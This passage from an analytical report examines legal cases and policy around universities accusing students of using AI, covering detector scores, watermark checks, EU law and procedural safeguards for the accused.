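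Adelphi failed on both counts. The judge found that the professor's email undermined the accusation on which the rest of the case depended. Adelphi had not given Newby the chance to consult an adviser, which its student code promised, and had not considered the other two detectors' results. It had also let the official who issued the decision rule on the appeal, which made the right of appeal meaningless. Adelphi argued that only its separate academic integrity code applied, but the judge found nothing in the student code that exempted such cases. She ordered the university to cancel the sanction and expunge the record, but did not grant the tuition refund Newby had also requested.

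The court's decision contains no finding that Newby did not use AI, although CBS News reported that it had made one. It also does not rule on whether Turnitin's detector is reliable. A university with the same 100% score might have won if it had given the student a fair hearing and an independent appeal. The law firm Steptoe therefore emphasises the court's view that students keep their procedural rights even when they are accused under a separate academic integrity code.

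Newby's technical evidence was no more transparent than Adelphi's, since he responded to one unexplained detector score with two more, from Grammarly and ZeroGPT. Those scores mattered in court because the university had ignored them, and the judge did not need to decide which detector was right.

### The Australian cases

Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. Bergin (2025), reporting for the Australian broadcaster ABC, writes that a nursing student named Madeleine received an email headed "Academic Integrity Concern" while she was on her final placement and applying for jobs. The investigation lasted six months, during which her transcript read "results withheld", according to the radio station Y94 (2025).

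According to NDTV's summary of the ABC's findings, the university relied on a single AI-generated report that highlighted suspicious passages, and students had to prove their innocence. Many learned of the accusation only at the end of the semester, when they had little time to respond. Dataconomy adds that integrity officers asked for handwritten and typed notes, which could be dozens of pages long, and complete internet search histories. One wrongly accused paramedic student objected that the officers were not police and had no search warrant.

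Students who had done nothing wrong were handing over their search histories, which are private and weak evidence. A visit to a chatbot's website could count against a student, but a history without one could not clear the student, who might have used another device.

ACU's deputy vice-chancellor called the published figures "substantially overstated" and said that the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. The record does not support the headlines that implied the university had wrongly accused all 6,000 students. The dismissal rate also does not measure how many accusations were wrong. If students had to prove their innocence, some who had not used AI could have failed to prove it, and some who had used it could have had their referrals dismissed for lack of evidence.

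Like ACU, the University of Melbourne has asked students to account for their work. Its integrity officers ask many students for drafts, notes, editing histories and an oral explanation, according to UMSU, the university's student union. UMSU's advocates have seen wrong allegations there. One student described months of uncertainty, though she praised staff for answering questions clearly. Drafts and a conversation about the essay are much better evidence than a search history because they concern the work itself. Relying on them can still disadvantage students who write in one sitting, delete their notes or speak English less confidently than they write it.

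### Complaints in England and Wales

Students in England and Wales can take a complaint to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) once they have completed their university's own procedures. The OIA considers whether the university followed those procedures and reached a reasonable decision. It does not retry the case or substitute its own academic judgement. Under its guidance on disciplinary procedures, the burden of proof is on the university.

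HEPI describes two complaints about language help, one over synonyms found on Google and the other over Grammarly. In both, the student's explanation became the main issue. The OIA upheld the first complaint in part and the second in full. Proving a detector wrong would not have been enough in either case, because the panel also had to understand what the student had done and whether the rules allowed it.

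### Findings that survived a challenge

A challenge can also fail. In November 2023 the Munich Administrative Court refused to intervene for an applicant whom the Technical University of Munich had excluded from selection for a master's programme after concluding that AI wrote part of the applicant's essay. The university relied on a software result and on examiners who considered the essay out of line with what applicants normally write. The court accepted this as prima facie evidence. Under German law, the applicant then had to show a serious possibility that the essay had been produced in some other way, and failed to do so.

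This kind of reasoning shifts much of the burden to the accused. It is defensible when examiners can point to specific features of the essay and the applicant can respond to them. It would be much less fair if the only feature they cited was that the essay was "too good for an applicant at this level", since an unusually able applicant would have no answer.

A school in Massachusetts had stronger evidence. In *Harris v. Adams*, the parents of a pupil at Hingham High School asked a federal court to order the school to change a grade and clear the pupil's disciplinary record. Turnitin had flagged part of a history project as AI-generated. The teacher then checked the document's revision history, which showed that the pupil had spent about 52 minutes on it, while most classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The project also cited books that did not exist. The parents mainly argued that the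 school's handbook had not clearly forbidden AI. In November 2024 the judge refused a preliminary injunction, which would have helped the pupil before a full trial, finding that the school had probably acted reasonably.

In the Hingham case, the detector only started the inquiry. The school would still have had a strong case without Turnitin's result. The pupil could have answered the rest of the evidence, for example by producing one of the missing books or showing that the work had been done in another document.

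### Why a detector score is hard to answer

People at a hearing can inspect the source behind a plagiarism match, as Goldbach pointed out, but not the basis of a detector's score. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi University Sued Over AI Allegation* (2025) adds that even a detector's makers can't say definitively why it reached a particular result. Some products now highlight passages and give reasons, but nobody outside the company can check whether those reasons match how the score was calculated.

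| | Plagiarism match | Detector score | Watermark result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the accuser can show | The copied source | A score, perhaps with highlighted passages | A match with a provider's key |
| Can the student inspect the basis? | Yes | No | No, because the key is secret |
| Can the student repeat the test? | Yes, by reading both texts | Depends on the product | Not at present for text from Claude or ChatGPT |
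| Can other software give a second opinion? | Yes | Yes, though it may disagree | No, because only the provider's key works |

A detector can be reliable even if how it works is secret, and a university can measure its error rate by testing it on old essays. But the error rate describes how the tool performs on average, so it gives a student facing a panel nothing specific to rebut. A student accused of copying can reply that the matching text is a common phrase or that they cited the source, while a student told that their essay resembles AI writing can only reply that they wrote it.

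A student can sometimes show that a detector reacts to their style by writing a new essay under supervision. If the same detector flags the new essay, the original flag becomes much weaker evidence that the student used AI. This works because the student's style is the same in both essays. It would not work against a watermark result, because chance matches are unrelated to style. The supervised essay would almost certainly pass whether or not the student had used AI for the first one.

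### Universities that dropped or restricted detectors

ACU stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025. *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm*, by the Australian education consultancy CAQA, lists ACU's concerns as reliability, false negatives and a lack of transparency for students. Vanderbilt, which switched off the same detector in 2023, also complained that Turnitin did not explain in detail how it decided that AI had written something. The University of Cape Town followed in October 2025, citing unreliable results and damage to students' trust.

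How much watermarks would help depends on why a university dropped its detector. One that dropped it over wrong flags could reasonably reconsider if a watermark check made far fewer of them, but one that dropped it because students could not see the basis of an accusation would have the same problem with a check that uses a secret key. Of ACU's three concerns, a good watermark check largely resolves the one about reliability, at least for wrong flags. It does worse than a good detector on false negatives while so much AI text carries no watermark the university can check, and it does nothing about opacity.

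Other universities have kept a detector but told staff not to rely on it alone, as the University of Melbourne did after Turnitin introduced its AI report in 2023. This approach is attractive because the software can draw attention to an essay without deciding the case. But ACU had a similar warning from Turnitin, which advised that its tool "should not be used as the sole basis for adverse actions against a student". According to the ABC, the university's case against students still depended on one report.

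A rule against relying solely on a detector score works only if the other evidence points to misconduct independently of the score. A lack of drafts does not, because many honest students keep none. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust*, a response to the ABC's reporting, describes accused students as carrying the burden of proving their innocence. A university that penalises students for having no drafts still places that burden on them.

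### Whether a student could repeat a watermark check

An accused student currently has almost no access to Anthropic's checking tools. Its text check is in private preview and open only to organisations that apply through a request form, including selected companies that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act. A student can use Anthropic's free Content Checker to look for signed metadata in a file, but not to check the wording of an essay. Anthropic plans to widen access to the text check over time.

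OpenAI's public checking page accepts images, audio and PDF files but does not search text for a watermark. Paying to use OpenAI's models would not alone give a student access to its text detector, because customers who turn on text watermarking still need separate approval to check for it. OpenAI plans to publish textGrain as open-source software, which would let outsiders examine the method, but they would still need OpenAI's key to check an essay from ChatGPT.

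*Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, the technology's inventor, told the news site EUobserver he was "gratified" to see the EU's law pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

The restriction matters because anyone with unlimited access could keep rewording an AI-written essay and checking it until the watermark disappeared. Giving every student a login would therefore make watermarks less useful. But an accused student needs only one check of a submitted text that they can no longer change, so the university or an independent body could run it for them without much risk.

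The European Commission's Code gives students limited help in challenging a wrong finding. A provider's tool must indicate what kind of check produced a result and let the user download a digitally signed record containing at least a timestamp, the identity of the detection tool and a hash of the text. A student could use the hash to find out whether the instructor had checked the submitted essay or another version, such as one with the assignment instructions pasted in.

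The signature shows that the record is genuine, but the result could still be wrong. The Code does not require the record to include a score, a p-value, a threshold or a false positive rate. Its list of verified expert users does not mention people accused on the basis of a check, although the list gives examples and may not be complete. The Code requires results to be clear to people who encounter the content and want to know its origin, which in a misconduct case means the instructor. It does not explicitly require anyone to give the student the signed record.

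The privacy rules bar providers from keeping the text they check, so they cannot produce a copy for an appeal months later. The student may be unable to confirm what the tool examined unless the instructor downloads the record and saves the exact text when the check is run. A later check should still be possible, because a provider that replaces its detection tool must ensure that the new one can find old marks.

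Repeating a check on the same essay with the same key would normally give the same result. It would reveal that someone had uploaded the wrong file but not that the essay matched by chance. To judge whether it did, the student needs to know how strong the match was, or the university needs to check passages that the first check did not cover. The student may also need to know how often checks with this key wrongly flag this kind of writing. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the real false positive rates of textGrain and SynthID-Text can exceed the advertised 1% for some keys or kinds of text.

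Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that the AI provider calibrates the detector, decides who may use it and handles disputes about its results. If the detector wrongly links a person to the provider's model, that person can contest the finding only with the provider's own tools. Nemecek and colleagues propose disclosed error rates, accredited audits and a dispute process that does not go through the provider alone.

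Anyone with the public key can check a publicly detectable watermark, but only the provider can create one. A student or an expert could therefore repeat the check without permission. People could also test how much rewording it takes to remove the mark, so a university would have to choose between making watermarks easier to contest and making them harder to evade. Allowing only accredited outsiders to obtain a score would avoid much of this conflict.

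Students accused on the basis of a correct watermark result can defend themselves without disputing the mark. The student whose Spanish essay Claude translated can show the Spanish draft and the saved conversation with Claude. A panel should also see the providers' own warnings about authorship, including Anthropic's statement that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive", because those companies know most about the evidence.

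### What EU law adds

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with reason to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. A student could report a provider whose check was much less reliable than the Act requires. But a university does not breach Article 50 by drawing too strong a conclusion from a watermark. Although a complaint about the provider might eventually improve the tool, the authority cannot overturn a misconduct finding.

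The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems would give students more protection if they applied to detectors. Annex III lists as high-risk those systems intended for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests". A detector sold for use on online exam answers fits this wording fairly well, but one used on coursework written at home over several weeks fits poorly, because such work is hard to describe as a test. A university might argue that the words cover only invigilation, while a student might reply that an assessed essay serves the same purpose as an exam. Annex III also covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, but a detector estimates who or what wrote a text, not what the student learned.

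Watermark checks are even less likely to qualify. The category depends on the provider's intended use for the system, and Anthropic and OpenAI offer their checks as provenance tools. A check that only counts favoured words may not be an AI system under the Act's definition, which requires software to infer how to produce its output. A check that uses a trained classifier to interpret the watermark could meet the definition more easily.

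If a detector did count as high-risk, its provider would have to declare its accuracy, and the university would have to assign competent people to oversee it and tell students it was in use. Under Article 86, a student significantly affected by a decision could demand a clear explanation of the detector's role in it. The Digital Omnibus Regulation postponed these rules until 2 December 2027, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright*.

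Data protection law already applies to these findings. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data, and the same reasoning should cover an essay and a detection result linked to its author. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Where the law permits such a decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can still insist on human involvement, give their side and contest the outcome.

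Universities will usually reply that a panel made the decision. The Court's ruling in *SCHUFA* (2023) weakens this reply. A German credit agency calculated the probability that people would repay loans, and banks decided whether to lend. The Court held that the agency's calculation could itself be an automated decision if the banks drew strongly on it. By analogy, a detector's score might fall under Article 22 if panels nearly always followed it, even though a person signed the letter. The Court has not applied this reasoning to accusations of AI use, and it probably would not cover a panel that really weighed other evidence.

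Where Article 22 applies, the student is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that this means an intelligible explanation of how the system used the person's data to reach the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the protected information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. As a compromise for watermarks, a court could examine the key or have an expert use it, while the student receives an explanation and is told how strong the match was.

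### Minimum safeguards

The Adelphi and ACU cases support giving students notice early enough to respond, along with everything the accuser has. For a detector, this means the product, its settings, the full report and the exact text the instructor submitted. For a watermark, it also means the signed record, the provider's name, the strength of the match and the false positive rate. If a provider returns only "watermark found", the university should ask for more detail before it opens a case, because otherwise neither the panel nor the student can tell a weak match from a strong one.

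The university should have to prove the misconduct. This matters most when evidence is scarce, because an honest student without drafts would lose if they had to prove their innocence. The standard of proof should also be chosen carefully. Adelphi's code requires a preponderance of the relevant information, which means that misconduct must be more likely than not. In the earlier example of 10,000 short passages, one watermark check produced 495 flags, of which 400 (81%) were correct. If every passage came from a different student, a panel that applied this standard to the flags alone could conclude that all 495 students had submitted AI text and be wrong about 95 of them.

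Independent evidence would reduce that number sharply. Suppose the university discusses the work with each flagged student and, to use invented figures, 70% of those who submitted AI text cannot explain it, compared with 10% of those who wrote their own. If the university acts only against students who cannot explain their work, it finds against 280 who used AI and about 10 who did not, so about 97% of its findings are correct. It also takes no action against 120 students who used AI. The benefit depends on the interviewer not being swayed by the flag. A department could protect against that by also interviewing some unflagged students, without telling the interviewer who was flagged.

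The evidence must also be relevant to the rule the student is accused of breaking. Hijazi proposes that universities treat a watermark as a reason for inquiry, and never as proof of misconduct on its own. Where a course allows language help, this follows from what a watermark can show. His proposal is among the most specific guidance on watermark results written for universities, but he is a consultant, so it binds no one until a university adopts it. In a course that bans AI altogether, a very strong match over a whole essay deserves more weight. Even then, the panel should rule out quotation, a mistaken upload and an error in the tool before it rejects the student's denial.

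Panels should consider the student's evidence and say why they accept or reject it. Under this rule, Adelphi would have had to address the two contrary detector results, and the university in the Grammarly complaint would have had to explain why it rejected the student's reading of the rules. A panel would not have to accept whichever detector gives the lowest score. Panels should ask the student only for material connected with the assignment, such as drafts and version histories, not for a complete search history.

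An adviser can help a student who is distressed, disabled or unsure of their English to make these points. The appeal should go to someone who had no part in the first decision, and a student who disputes a watermark result should be able to have someone other than the accuser repeat the check. Until the university reaches a decision, it should avoid consequences it cannot reverse. If it has to withhold a grade, it should set a deadline for the investigation and mark the transcript in a way that does not suggest guilt, because even if it cleared Madeleine after six months, she might already have missed graduate jobs.
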